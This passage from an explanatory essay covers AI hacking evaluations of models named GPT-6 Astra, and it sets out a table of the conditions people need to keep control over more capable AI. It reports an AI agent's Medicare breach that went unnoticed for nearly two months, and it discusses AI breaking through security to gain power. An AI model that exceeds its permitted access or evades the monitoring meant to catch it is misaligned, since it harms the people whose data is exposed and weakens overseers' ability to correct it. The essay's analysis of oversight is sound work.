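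The December test was easier than a real attack in important ways. The network had no active defenders to notice the intruder and cut off its access, and five hours might be long enough for an alert security team to respond. A mistake in the set-up also gave the models extra access at the start, and AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make them refuse such work.

The security company Irregular also found limits when it tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model's success rate on hard challenges was 39 per cent, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any challenge in the most difficult category.

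The results matter for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, which relies on computer security to keep a capable system from gaining power. If AI can break through strong security, access limits may not hold unless somebody is also watching.

Restricting access to models may help only for a while. In AISI's tests in 2025, models that anyone could download were 6 to 10 months behind the best ones, and AISI later found smaller gaps. It cautions that these gaps may not predict how soon downloadable models will match the most recent advances. If they keep up, anyone could have a model during 2027 that is as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra but lacks its safeguards.

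Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to help defenders more than attackers, because defenders can find and fix flaws in their own systems first. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is less confident. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) quotes one of its senior officials, Dave Chismon, as warning that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker loses little if an AI agent crashes the target's computers, but a hospital that lets an agent change its own network could lose patients' records.

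Software makers released fixes at record rates over the summer, but by September attacks had not risen to match. In November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in attacks that used AI, but Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, says none of the weaknesses involved were new. Ordinary precautions would have stopped many of these attacks, so much depended on whether organisations had taken them.

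### What a weaker party needs

A slower, less capable party can keep control under certain conditions. People met some of them at the end of 2026:

| Condition | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| They can tell what the stronger party is doing | Partly met. Tests caught problems in GPT-6.1 Astra, but OpenAI took nearly two months to find its agent's Medicare breach. |
| They hold something it needs and cannot take | Mostly met. People still run the power stations and chip factories. |
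| They can stop it before the damage is permanent | Met for many uses of models on a company's own servers. Not met for downloaded models. |
| They can manage without it | Met in most workplaces, but less secure where people have stopped practising the work themselves. |
| Their rivals accept similar limits | Mostly unmet. Rules differ between countries, and competition between developers is intense. |

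A failure in one row can make success in another useless. Owning the power station doesn't help people if they don't know anything is wrong. A government that knows an AI is misbehaving may still leave it running if hospitals can't work without it, or if a rival country would keep its own system on.

The ability to manage without AI is the easiest condition to lose by accident, because each step towards dependence saves money and nothing seems to go wrong. It is also easy to test. A hospital or ministry could switch off its AI systems for one day a year, as some organisations already practise working without their computers, and record which work stopped. If the list grew each year and included work that nobody on the staff could still do, people would be losing control even though they could still switch the systems off.
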